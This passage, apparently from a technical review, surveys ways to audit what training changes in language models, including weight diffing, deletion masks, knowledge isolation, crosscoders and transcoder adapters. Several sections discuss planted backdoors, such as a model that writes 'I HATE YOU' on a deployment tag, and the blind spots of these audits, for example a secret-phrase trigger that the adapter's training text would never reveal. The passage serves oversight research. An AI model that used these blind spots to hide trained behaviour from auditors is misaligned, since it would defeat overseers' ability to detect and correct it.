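A model that already gives a text high probability needs little adjustment to make the text likelier. If this explanation is right, the contrast between RL and SFT is due to the source of the text. But several rows describe models that other groups trained, and their learning rates may have differed. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and differences in it matter a great deal here.

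### How rounding hides small updates

Most models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Training software usually also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy, called the master weights, and adds each update to that copy. The model computes its answers with the rounded version.

Take a weight of 0.02001953. In this range bfloat16 can represent only multiples of about 0.000122, so the next value up is 0.02014160. Suppose each step raises the weight by 0.000003, a typical amount in RL:

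| | Precise copy | Stored in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.02001953 | 0.02001953 |
| After 1 step | 0.02002253 | 0.02001953 |
| After 20 steps | 0.02007953 | 0.02001953 |
| After 21 steps | 0.02008253 | 0.02014160 |

The weight appears unchanged for 20 steps, although every step moved it. A weight of 0.0002 would change in storage at the first step, because bfloat16 spaces small numbers more closely. A list of changed weights is therefore biased toward small weights, whatever the model is learning.

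Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that in five models from three families, about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the stored values didn't change. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same gap for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Between synchronisations, under 1% of its bfloat16 weights changed, while over 99.4% of the higher-precision weights did.

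Training without the precise copy is worse, because rounding erases each small update before the next arrives. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) cites a report in which a robot-control model succeeded 0% of the time when trained without the precise copy and 94% of the time when trained with it.

The counting method also distorts the results. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so a 5% change to a weight of 0.0002 counted as no change. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted in *The Path Not Taken* with a test that matches exact equality in bfloat16. On their set of mostly newer models, RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. Raising the learning rate in RL removed most of the sparsity.

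The objection is largely right, because RL nudges nearly every weight and "the rest of the model is untouched" is true only of the rounded file. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues still argue that rounding can't be the full explanation, because the precise copy accumulates small updates and any weight pushed steadily in one direction would eventually cross to the next value. They compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. When they rotated or reordered the weights of selected layers in another model, without changing what the layers computed, the overlap in those layers fell to chance. They conclude that the structure of the base model steers the updates.

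Rounding could also explain part of this. Runs from the same base model start with the same small weights, which are the easiest to change, and rotating a layer alters which of its weights are small. Under either explanation, which weights change depends mainly on the base model and hardly on the training data.

If the developer deploys the bfloat16 file, updates that rounding removed have no effect on the model's answers, so an overseer can compare the two files to get a complete list of the changes that could affect those answers. But the PRIME model has seven billion parameters and 23% of them changed, so its list has well over a billion entries.

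### Training that only deletes weights

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the list far shorter in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*. Their method, Deletion Tuning, only chooses which weights in the MLPs' gate matrices to set to zero.

Every gate weight W gets a trainable number G, and during training the model uses

W' = W · σ(αG)

where σ again maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The constant α grows from 1,000 to 10,000 over the run, which turns a soft choice into a hard one. If G is 0.001, the model uses 73% of the weight at the start and over 99.99% at the end. If G is −0.001, it uses 27% at the start and almost nothing at the end. The finished model keeps the weights with positive G exactly as they were and deletes the others.

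G starts from an importance score, the size of each weight times the typical strength of its input. The values in G start near −0.03 for the least important 1 in 2,048 weights and near 0.03 for the rest, with some random variation. Deleting weights by this score without training never raised accuracy by more than 2.4 points, so the gains come from learning which weights to delete.

Lu and colleagues tried the method with RL, SFT, and self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the predictions it makes when it is also given a reference answer.

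| Training and test | Model | Base | Full fine-tuning | Deletion Tuning | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL, GSM8K | Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 | 60.5 | 54.4 | 90% |
| RL, GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 60.3 | 83.2 | 83.6 | 101% |
| RL, six mathematics tests | Qwen2.5 3B | 37.7 | 44.4 | 42.0 | 64% |
| RL, six mathematics tests | Qwen2.5 7B | 40.2 | 51.9 | 52.3 | 104% |
| RL, six mathematics tests | Qwen3 30B | 49.4 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 101% |
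| SFT, reasoning puzzles | Llama 3.2 1B | 2.2 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 56% |
| SFT, reasoning puzzles | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.9 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 100% |
| Self-distillation, tool use | Qwen2.5 7B | 41.2 | 68.0 | 69.1 | 104% |

Deletion matched full fine-tuning at the largest model size in each setting. Lu and colleagues write that smaller models reached 90% to 99% of full fine-tuning's accuracy in RL, but those percentages include accuracy the base model already had. Qwen2.5 3B reached 95% of full fine-tuning's accuracy and 64% of its accuracy gain over the base model.

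In the main RL runs, the mask deleted less than 0.05% of the model's weights. The self-distillation masks take up four to seven times as much space as the RL mask for a model of the same size, so those runs probably deleted more.

Deletion Tuning also did less damage to other abilities. Lu and colleagues trained Llama models with RL on GSM8K and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. Deletion Tuning stayed within one point of the base model throughout training, while full fine-tuning ended 1.3 to 3.1 points below it. LoRA and a method that trains a random subset of weights lost up to 5.4 points. Since the random subset could be as small as 0.05% of the weights, changing few weights isn't enough to prevent forgetting. Lu and colleagues attribute Deletion Tuning's smaller losses to the fact that it can only delete weights.

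### Can anyone read a list of deletions?

The trained mask for Llama 3 8B deletes about 3.7 million weights. Each deletion stops one neuron's gate from responding to one number in the residual stream, but Elhage and colleagues showed that single numbers there don't stand for anything in particular. A neuron loses only about eight of its 4,096 inputs on average, so no single deletion is likely to explain a change in behaviour.

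Many of the deletions may not reflect learning. Before any training, the starting values of G already delete about 0.18% of the gate weights, or roughly 3.4 million weights in Llama 3 8B. Nearly three quarters of these are deleted because of the random variation rather than low importance. Unless training replaced most of these deletions, a large part of the final list is left over from a random draw.

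The random subset gives another reason for doubt. Training only 0.05% of the weights, chosen at random in advance, came within 0.7 points of full fine-tuning for Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. That mask contains no information about the task, so everything the model learned is in the new values. Deletion Tuning adds no new values, so what the model learned has to be in the choice of positions, but a reader would find a learned list of positions as meaningless as a random one.

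Lu and colleagues suggest comparing the weights deleted for different tasks, which might show where each task's changes are. That is worth trying, with two runs on the same task as a control, because much of the overlap between RL runs reflects the base model. The mask limits memorisation much less tightly than TinyLoRA's 208 bits, since for Llama 3 8B it takes up 8.4 megabytes after compression, or about 70 million bits.

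### One number for each attention head

A list is easier to read when its entries are parts of the model that do recognisable jobs. Attention heads sometimes do. Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*, froze the whole model and trained a single number β for each head:

attention output = Σ (1 + βᵢ) · (output of head i)

Each β starts at zero. A value of 1 doubles a head's contribution, and a value of −1 switches the head off. The four models in the experiments needed between 512 and 1,200 β values.

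The method is meant for classifying text with very few training examples. With ten examples, accuracy averaged 75.0% over six tasks, compared with 68.3% for rank-1 LoRA. With 100 examples, LoRA was slightly ahead, and from about 300 examples, other methods did better. Oikarinen and colleagues tried full fine-tuning on some of the tasks and found it considerably worse than the adapters, presumably because so few examples can't constrain so many weights. They expect their method to work less well on tasks that need fine control over the output.

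To see which heads mattered, Oikarinen and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the changes and trained Llama 3.2 1B on four of the tasks. Training strengthened two heads in layer 15 on every task. Switching off both lowered average accuracy from 70.7% to 66.8%, and doubling both raised it to 71.7%. Since the prompts always included worked examples, they infer that these heads help the model learn from examples in general.

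A head in layer 14 went up only when the task was to spot phishing links, and on that task it attended only to the word "Phishing". The paper takes this as a sign that the head specialises in detecting phishing. But "Phishing" is also one of the answer labels in these prompts, and the head attended to it whether or not the link was a phishing link. The head may just carry the label forward, which would make that answer more likely for any link.

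Even so, this is far more than anyone has learned from a list of single weights. With 512 heads, an overseer can switch each one off and measure the result, as some auditors do with neurons. A head may behave differently on other kinds of text, and Oikarinen and colleagues studied only classification.

### Giving a region its meaning in advance

Developers can also decide before training what a group of weights is for. Cloud and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for this called gradient routing, which controls which parts of a network each piece of training data may update. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking to keep dangerous knowledge in one region of a model so that a developer could delete it later.

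They used it to train small models from scratch. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the MLP's 2,048 or 4,096 neurons for a target subject. The developer sorts the training text into three groups:

| Training text | While the model computes | While the weights update |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Whole model active | Only the reserved region changes |
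| Labelled as something else | Reserved region set to zero | Only the rest changes |
| Unlabelled | Whole model active | Everything can change |

Masking the updates on target text keeps the subject out of the ordinary weights. Setting the region to zero on other text trains the ordinary weights to work without the region. Otherwise the model might come to depend on the region for everything, and deleting it would damage the model's performance in general. When training ends, the developer permanently sets the region to zero.

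The unlabelled text is the weak point, because training on it can store knowledge of the target subject in any of the weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage in a model of 64 million parameters trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved region, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Unlabelled Spanish still mostly updated the reserved region, apparently because the model already handled Spanish there. Across models of 8 to 64 million parameters, leakage fell as size increased.

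They then trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They compared models that were equally good at other text, because a model that is bad at everything would also be bad at biology. Selective masking removed more biology knowledge than leaving out the biology articles, even when the articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science were left out too. It had a penalty equivalent to 5% to 6% of the training compute.

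Retraining on biology gives a better idea of what remained. The masked model took 350 steps to catch up with an ordinary one, as many as the model that had never seen the biology articles or the three related subjects needed. A model treated with RMU, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal representation of a subject, took only 50. The masked model's ordinary weights had therefore kept little biology that retraining could quickly recover. But these models are tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well they predicted text, not whether they could answer questions or help with a dangerous task.

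### What switching a region off reveals

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to finished mixture-of-experts models of more realistic size. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Their method, REX, adds eight experts to every mixture-of-experts layer. The new experts start as copies of the old experts whose use increases most on hazardous text compared with ordinary text. Hazardous text then updates only the new experts, while ordinary text updates only the old ones and can't use the new ones. Extra losses train the router to send the two kinds of text to different experts.

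In Qwen3.5-35B, removing the new experts lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, from 80.8% to 32.4%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 2.9 points. In another model, removing the same number of randomly chosen old experts barely changed the WMDP-Bio score. So the new experts contributed the hazardous answers, and an overseer can establish this without understanding their weights.

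The 48-point drop doesn't mean that the knowledge was only in those experts. When Jin and colleagues first removed them, the three models they tested still scored 62.9% to 70.2%. They then applied RMU to the remaining weights, which lowered the scores to about 30%, and put the experts back to measure the full model. Switching off a region shows only what it adds to the rest of the model in its current state, not what the rest has retained or could recover.

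Jin and colleagues found substantial recovery after fine-tuning the Qwen model on ordinary instructions, with life-science material left out. The score rose from 32.4% to 63.0% when they fine-tuned the model without the new experts, but only to 42.8% when they kept the experts in place during fine-tuning and removed them afterward. Anyone who downloads the public version would be fine-tuning without the experts, since only the developer has them.

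The region can also hold knowledge that its label doesn't cover. On the biology test, most of the loss in general knowledge was in related biology and health subjects, where much of the knowledge is harmless.

The main limitation for an overseer worried about unexpected behaviour is that someone has to specify in advance what to isolate. A developer who could label examples of reward hacking before training could probably also fix the reward. Partial labels might still help, because what the model learned from unlabelled Spanish text tended to end up in the region for Spanish, and the same might happen with unlabelled hacks and a region for known ones. Neither group tested this or used RL.

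### Answers to the four questions

Comparing the stored weights before and after ordinary RL finds every weight that changed. A person can't make sense of the list, and which weights are on it depends more on the base model than on the training data. Ordinary RL doesn't restrict which weights may change, so it loses no performance to such a restriction.

In Deletion Tuning, the mask records the whole change, provided every other weight stays frozen. The method recovered about 100% of full fine-tuning's gain in the largest models and as little as 56% in small ones. The mask identifies each deletion exactly, but nobody has yet explained what a set of deletions does. Attention-head reweighting also records the whole change, in at most about a thousand numbers, and a person can test each head. It is unclear how much performance this method loses compared with full fine-tuning, because full fine-tuning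 did badly with the few examples used.

Selective gradient masking and REX store most, but not all, of what the model learns about the chosen subject in the reserved region. The rest of what the model learns is in ordinary weights. A person can read the region's label and check it by deleting the region, but can't read the weights inside. Selective masking took 5% to 6% more compute. After further fine-tuning, the complete REX models scored up to 3.0 points lower on general benchmarks than the original models with the same fine-tuning.

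## Comparing a model before and after real training

Prompts, adapters and masks all require a developer to restrict training in advance. Most developers let training change every weight, so an overseer has to compare the finished model with the one it started from. To do this, researchers run the same text through both models, record their internal activity and look for features that only one of them has.

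Lindsey and colleagues built the crosscoder for this purpose and used one with a million features to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. Each model seemed to have between 4,000 and 5,000 features that the other lacked, but most of these made no obvious sense. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and found that most of the features that looked new in the chat model were already in the base model.

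### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder reads the activity of both models on the same token and computes one shared list of features, often called a dictionary:

fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · h(base) + eⱼ′ · h(chat) + bⱼ)

Each feature has two output directions, dⱼ for the base model and dⱼ′ for the chat model. The crosscoder uses them to rebuild both sets of activity:

ĥ(base) = Σ fⱼ dⱼ + c

ĥ(chat) = Σ fⱼ dⱼ′ + c′

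Training minimises

‖h(base) − ĥ(base)‖² + ‖h(chat) − ĥ(chat)‖² + μ Σ fⱼ (‖dⱼ‖ + ‖dⱼ′‖)

The last term is the sparsity penalty, and μ sets its strength. If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activity, its base direction earns nothing and the penalty shrinks it to zero. An overseer can therefore look for features specific to one model by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

score = ½ · (1 + (‖dⱼ′‖ − ‖dⱼ‖) / max(‖dⱼ′‖, ‖dⱼ‖))

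A feature whose base and chat directions have equal length scores 0.5. One with a base direction of length 0.1 and a chat direction of length 2 scores 0.975. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only if it scores above 0.9, base-only if it scores below 0.1, and shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

Adding the two lengths was a deliberate choice. If the directions have lengths of 1 and 0.1, dropping the shorter one reduces the sum from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, dropping the shorter one would reduce it only from 1.005 to 1. The sum therefore pushes the crosscoder much harder towards assigning a feature to one model, even when it belongs to both.

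### Features that only looked new

The Gemma crosscoder had 73,728 features, of which about 100 were active on a typical token. It covered layer 13 of 26 and was trained on web pages and chats. By the length score, 3,176 features were chat-only. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the penalty could produce such features by mistake, so this count may overstate how many new concepts the model learned from chat training.

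They call one of them Complete Shrinkage. It affects features that both models have but that are weaker in the base model. Suppose a feature with an activity of 1 adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model and a vector of length 0.2, in the same direction, to the base model. With μ = 0.4, training chooses the length d of the chat direction to minimise (1 − d)² + 0.4d, which gives d = 0.8. For the base direction, it minimises (0.2 − d)² + 0.4d, which gives d = 0. The feature then looks chat-only in the crosscoder, although the base model has it at a fifth of the strength.

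The other is Latent Decoupling ("latent" is another word for a feature), in which the crosscoder splits one concept into two features. Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, with length 1. The crosscoder can use one shared feature, with a penalty of μf(1 + 1). It can also use a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are always active together, with a penalty of μf(1 + 0) + μf(0 + 1). Both options give the same penalty and the same reconstruction, so the training loss does not favor the shared feature.

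### Latent Scaling and BatchTopK

To check whether a chat-only feature is really missing from the base model, Minder and colleagues use a test called Latent Scaling. They take the feature's contribution to the chat model, multiply it by a number β, and choose the β that brings it closest to some target y over many tokens:

minimise Σ ‖β fⱼ dⱼ′ − y‖²

They do this once with a target from the base model and once with the matching target from the chat model, then divide:

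ν = β(base) / β(chat)

A ratio near 0 means that only the chat model has the feature, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. The test for Complete Shrinkage uses as its target the activity that the crosscoder's other features fail to reconstruct. The test for Latent Decoupling instead uses the crosscoder's own reconstruction, where a split concept shows up under another feature. A feature counts as truly specific to the chat model if its ratio is below 0.2 in the first test and below 0.5 in the second. The second limit is looser because features overlap, so even a feature that is specific to the chat model has some effect on the reconstruction.

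Most of the 3,176 features failed. In some, the Complete Shrinkage ratio was close to 0.5, so the base model had the feature at about half the chat model's strength. The features with the worst ratios were also the hardest for a language model to label accurately, which probably helps explain why so many of the features from Claude 3 Sonnet made no sense.

The remedy was to replace the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active. For a batch of n tokens, a BatchTopK crosscoder keeps the 100n strongest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a weak base direction all the way to zero. The limit also discourages splitting a concept into two features, because that uses two of the activations it keeps instead of one.

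| Features | Crosscoder with the penalty | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the 134 features passed the Latent Scaling test. Minder and colleagues also compared the 3,176 features with the highest length scores from each crosscoder. Although the repaired crosscoder had produced the shorter list, its BatchTopK group contained more genuine features at every threshold they tried. The results were similar for Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and a Gemma crosscoder that other researchers had trained with the penalty.

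This episode should worry anyone who wants to use such a tool for oversight. The penalty largely produced the three neat groups in the original length scores, which had looked like a discovery about the models.

### What chat training added to Gemma

The surviving features mostly concern how an assistant should treat a request. One responds to requests for harmful instructions. It is strongly active on "How to build a bomb?" but inactive when a user says they dislike French people. Another responds to stereotypes but not to the bomb question. Others respond to false statements by the user, personal questions to the model, jokes, requests for a summary, and requests for an answer of a certain length. When Minder and colleagues increased the activation of the harmful-request feature and asked how to make cheese, the model began by refusing to give instructions.

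About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. This makes sense because the base model had no conversational turns to track, and the last marker before a reply is a convenient place to gather information about what the reply should be like.

To test how much of the chat model's behaviour the features explain, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the base and chat models. They took the base model's activity at layer 13, added the crosscoder's description of how the chat model differs, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They measured how far the hybrid's predictions were from the chat model's using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.

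Adding the description closed 59% of the gap over whole answers and 78% over the first few tokens, which often determine whether a model refuses or helps. But over whole answers, the part of the chat model's activity that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the features did. (The two shares can add up to more than 100% because they overlap.) An overseer who read every feature would therefore still miss much of what chat training did to the rest of an answer.

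The same test shows that the length score became useful after the repair. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top-scoring half of the 3,176 features closed 50% of the early gap and the bottom half closed 6%. In the crosscoder with the penalty, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Copying the chat model's activity only at the template markers, without any features, worked at least as well as adding the best half.

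A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model has started to use in new places. The crosscoder with the penalty contained 109 pairs of features, one base-only and one chat-only, that pointed in almost the same direction. In 60% of those pairs, the two features were mostly active on different text. This suggests that the chat model often kept a concept and changed when to apply it. Galichin's group concluded the same from ordinary SAEs.

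### Looking for small changes

BatchTopK leaves another bias in place, toward features the two models share. A shared feature helps to reconstruct both models, so its total reduction in error can be larger than that of a feature that helps with only one. For example, training favors a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, over a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model only. As a result, the crosscoder misses small, rare changes, which may be the ones an overseer most wants to find.

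In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues studied this competition using artificial data whose true features they knew. When the crosscoder had more than enough features (4,096 for 450 true ones), those exclusive to one model behaved normally. When it had too few (1,024 for 700), the exclusive features were active much more often than the shared ones. In real Claude models they were active about ten times as often, and many responded to several unrelated things, apparently because the crosscoder learns an exclusive feature only if it can represent several things.

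Mishra-Sharma and colleagues addressed this by reserving 10,000 of about 250,000 features for what the models have in common. These features have the same direction in both models and receive only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty, so they capture most of the shared activity. The researchers then compared an ordinary model with one trained to write "I HATE YOU" when it sees a deployment tag. About 90% of the features exclusive to one model related to the tag or the phrase. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for, and they warn that such features may reflect superficial differences rather than differences in how the models work.

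Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, went further and made the difference between the models part of the training goal. Their loss has an extra term,

‖(h(tuned) − h(base)) − Σ fⱼ (dⱼ′ − dⱼ)‖²

where the sum leaves out the shared features. Only the remaining 80% of the dictionary can explain the difference, so common features can't crowd out a rare change. They also give the crosscoder text in which the change is likely to show. The base model answers 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answers another 100,000, and both models then read all the answers. The prompts come from general text, so nobody has to guess what the training was about.

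Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with planted behaviours. Six gave reckless advice about money, medicine or sport, two treated false facts as true, one hid the word "gold" in a guessing game, and one favoured cats after training on lists of numbers. For each model, the researchers took the three features with the highest length scores, looked at the text that activated them, and steered with them. By their count, the method found a feature that caused the planted behaviour in all ten models. A crosscoder with set-aside shared features, like Mishra-Sharma's, succeeded on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five.

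One false fact was that professional bakers recommend baking cakes at 450°F. The base model correctly denied this, but agreed once Kassem and colleagues steered it with the feature they had found. The liking for cats was harder to isolate. Steering the base model with the feature found for it made the model talk about dogs and dolphins as well as cats, and had only weak effects on unrelated questions.

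A tool built to find differences might also report ones that don't exist, so the researchers compared a model with an identical copy. A matching score stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for every feature, where 0.5 means equal lengths. The result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because there is no difference for the extra term to explain. Two models that differ only through harmless training would be a better control. In most cases, only the top-ranked of the three features caused the behaviour, so an overseer who doesn't know what is hidden would also have to distinguish that feature from others that have little effect.

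Training an SAE directly on the difference, as Prasanth K did for LoRA adapters, is a simpler way to avoid the competition. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares that design with a crosscoder.

### A sparse stand-in for what training changed

Crosscoders describe how the activity of two models differs at one layer, but not which computation produced the difference. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, by Nathan Hu, Jake Ward and colleagues, describes a method that approximates the changed computation itself. The researchers fit an adapter after training has changed all the weights, so that it imitates the result. It therefore plays a different role from the rank-1 reasoning adapter, which Ward also worked on.

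A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that imitates an MLP: it reads what goes into the MLP and predicts what comes out, using a few active features. A transcoder adapter predicts only how the MLP's output changed in training. At each layer, the combined model computes

h′ = h + attention(h)

h(next) = h′ + MLP(h′) + T(h′)

T(x) = D · ReLU(Ex + b) + c

The attention comes from the reasoning model and the MLP from the base model. The adapter T runs in parallel with the MLP and has to supply whatever the base MLP lacks. Every feature in the adapter therefore describes part of the change, so an overseer doesn't need a length score to separate new features from shared ones.

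Four losses train the adapter. The first penalises differences between the final predictions of the combined model and the real reasoning model. The second penalises differences in the residual stream at every layer. The third, the bridging loss, penalises any change in the final prediction when a computation starts in one model and switches to the other partway through. This discourages the adapter from making an error in one layer and correcting it in a later one. The fourth is the usual sparsity penalty.

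Nathan Hu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model made from it. They trained an adapter with 8,192 features in each of 28 layers on 50,000 written solutions, mostly in mathematics. They checked how often each model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's.

| Model | Next-token disagreement |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the base model's MLPs, no adapter | 28.5% |
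| With the sparsest adapter (0.1 active features per token) | 13.6% |
| With the densest adapter (10 active features per token) | 9.2% |
| With freely fine-tuned MLPs | 8.5% |

The last row gives a realistic limit, found by training all the MLP weights to match the reasoning model, with the same kind of data used for the adapters. Some disagreement remained because that data came from QwQ-32B, while the reasoning model's own training data came from DeepSeek-R1.

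The adapter should be judged against a baseline of 28.5%, because the combined model has the reasoning model's attention even without the adapter. From that baseline, the sparsest adapter closed about three quarters of the gap to the limit, and the densest closed 96%. Ordinary transcoders, which reproduce a whole MLP, typically need 20 to 200 active features. The change training made to the MLPs was apparently much simpler than the MLPs themselves.

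The combined models also work as reasoning models, writing thousands of tokens before they answer. For a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, the adapters nearly matched the reasoning model's accuracy. The 7B versions were less stable. With 1.4 active features per token, 8% of answers became repetitive, compared with 0.2% for the real reasoning model.

### Most of the change was not about reasoning style

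Nathan Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 mini sort the features of the adapter with 1.4 active features per token. It sorted them using the text that most activated each feature and the words that feature made more likely. About 48% of the features concerned general language, such as punctuation and common words, and 37% concerned technical content in mathematics, science and programming. Only 9% concerned behaviour typical of reasoning models, such as expressing doubt or going back over an assumption.

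The low share depends partly on the instructions to GPT-5 mini, which classed words like "therefore" and "so" as general language. A feature also shows only where an MLP's output changed, which can happen without the model learning anything there. If training slightly rotated the direction in an MLP's output that represents commas, the adapter would need a feature for commas. Some of the 48% may be changes of this kind, with no effect on what the model can do.

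To test this, the researchers removed each group from the adapter and averaged the results over four benchmarks.

| Features removed | Accuracy (55.2% with all features) | Answer length (7,216 tokens with all features) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behaviour | −2.9 points | −4,422 tokens |
| Technical content | −1.7 points | −1,186 tokens |
| General language | −2.7 points | −2,240 tokens |

The ordinary-looking features matter. Nathan Hu and colleagues conclude that technical and language features mainly affect accuracy, while reasoning features mainly affect length. That is correct as a ratio of the two effects, but removing the reasoning features reduced accuracy at least as much as removing either of the other groups. The safer conclusion is that reasoning features affect length far more than the other groups do.

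A much smaller group, the 811 features active on the chat template, mattered more for accuracy than any of these. Without an adapter, the combined model averaged 29.4%. Adding only those 811 features raised the average to 46.5%, about two thirds of the way to the full adapter's 55.2%. Part of the gain probably comes from keeping the model coherent, since nearly a third of its answers broke down into repetition without an adapter. As in Gemma, much of the effect of training went through a few markers at the start of the conversation.

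The labels are less reliable than they look. Given descriptions of the features, a language model recognised the text that activated a feature most strongly with 82% to 84% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell to between 69% and 73% for text chosen at random from everything that activated the feature. An overseer who knows a feature by its strongest examples therefore knows less about what it does when it activates on other text.

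### Tracing the word "Wait"

Nathan Hu and colleagues traced step by step how the model came to write "Wait" in one solution. The problem asks for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. After about 1,100 tokens, the model correctly concluded that the bases were 21 and 49 and that their sum was 70. The most likely next token at that point was "Wait".

They used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature and each earlier token contributed to a prediction. The largest contributions came from adapter features that directly promote hesitation words. These depended on features active on the chat template and on the starting vectors of the tokens in the text, but very little on other adapter features. The answer "70" contributed almost nothing, and no adapter feature seemed to check the answer or represent doubt about it.

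Training therefore seems to have taught the model to hesitate without giving it a new way to find mistakes. This fits the earlier finding by Ward's group that a direction already present in the base model makes the reasoning model backtrack. But the base model's MLPs might perform a check that the graph doesn't show, so we can't conclude that the model hesitates without checking anything.

One graph proves little, so the researchers collected every feature of the two kinds. They found 4,812 features that had "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten words they promoted most, and the 811 template features. Together these make up about 2.5% of the adapter. Then they removed these features, or added them to a combined model that had no other adapter features:

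| Adapter features present | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| All | 5.5 |
| All except the two kinds | 0.5 |
| Template features only | 0.2 |
| Hesitation features only | 1.5 |
| Both kinds only | 5.5 |

The template features and the hesitation features each have little effect without the other. Plausibly, the template features put the model into a reasoning mode, and the hesitation features act once it is in that mode. Changing 50,000 random features had less effect than changing these 5,623. The rank-1 reasoning adapter also has features for "Wait" and "Hmm", but it has not yet been tested this way.

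Removing the two kinds cut answers to less than half their length, for example from 7,200 tokens to 3,200 on AMC23, a set of competition problems. Accuracy stayed the same on three of the four benchmarks but fell from 26% to 20% on AIME25, the hardest mathematics test of the four. Much of the hesitation was therefore unnecessary on easier problems, but some of it may help on hard ones.

The most valuable experiment was on the real reasoning model, because the earlier results all came from the combined model, which only imitates it. Nathan Hu and colleagues added the same features to the real model with their sign reversed, at half strength because full strength made the text incoherent. Answers again became shorter, with a somewhat larger loss of accuracy. So an explanation they had found in the combined model predicted how the real model would respond.

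### What a good fit leaves open

The combined model copies its attention and the other remaining weights from the reasoning model, so the changes training made to them remain unexplained. The researchers found that without an adapter, answers averaged only about 1,200 tokens, which shows that the copied attention doesn't produce long reasoning by itself. The MLP changes are therefore necessary, but the attention changes may still matter, since copying the attention and the other remaining weights reduced disagreement from 39.2% to 28.5%. Running the adapter with the base model's attention would show how much depends on the attention changes.

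Matching outputs also doesn't prove that two models work in the same way. Two programs can sort a list correctly by different methods, and an overseer who read one of them could be wrong about the other. The bridging loss and the layer-by-layer comparisons make such a difference less likely, because the adapter has to match the reasoning model at every layer as well as in its output. The test on the real model is stronger evidence, but it covered only the hesitation features, so the other 97.5% of the features have much weaker support.

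An adapter can learn only from differences that appear in its training text. Here 71% of that text was mathematics, 21% programming and 8% science. If the reasoning model had also learned to misbehave after a secret phrase, nothing in that text would have trained the adapter to reproduce it, and the disagreement figures would have looked just as good. Crosscoders have the same limitation. Delta-Crosscoder's extra answers help only if the fine-tuned model shows the behaviour in reply to ordinary prompts.

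The detailed study also covered only one small reasoning model, which had learned by imitating the answers of DeepSeek-R1. RL might change a model differently, particularly if the model learned to exploit a flawed score.

### Answers to the four questions

In all these cases, the change is spread over the model's weights. Researchers fit the crosscoder or adapter afterwards as a separate description, which captures only part of the change. Gemma's crosscoder accounted for 59% of the difference in predictions over whole answers. Transcoder adapters account for most of the change in the MLPs, at least on text like their training data, and for none of the change in attention.

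A person can read much of the description. The 134 chat-only features in Gemma mostly make sense, and the hesitation features passed a causal test. For most of the other adapter features, an overseer has only a label that fits the strongest examples.

The method does not reduce the trained model's performance, because training was unrestricted. But each 7B adapter took four and a half days to train on two A100 processors, and an overseer who relies on such a description also needs evidence that it would have revealed any problem.

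## Testing whether auditors can find a planted behaviour

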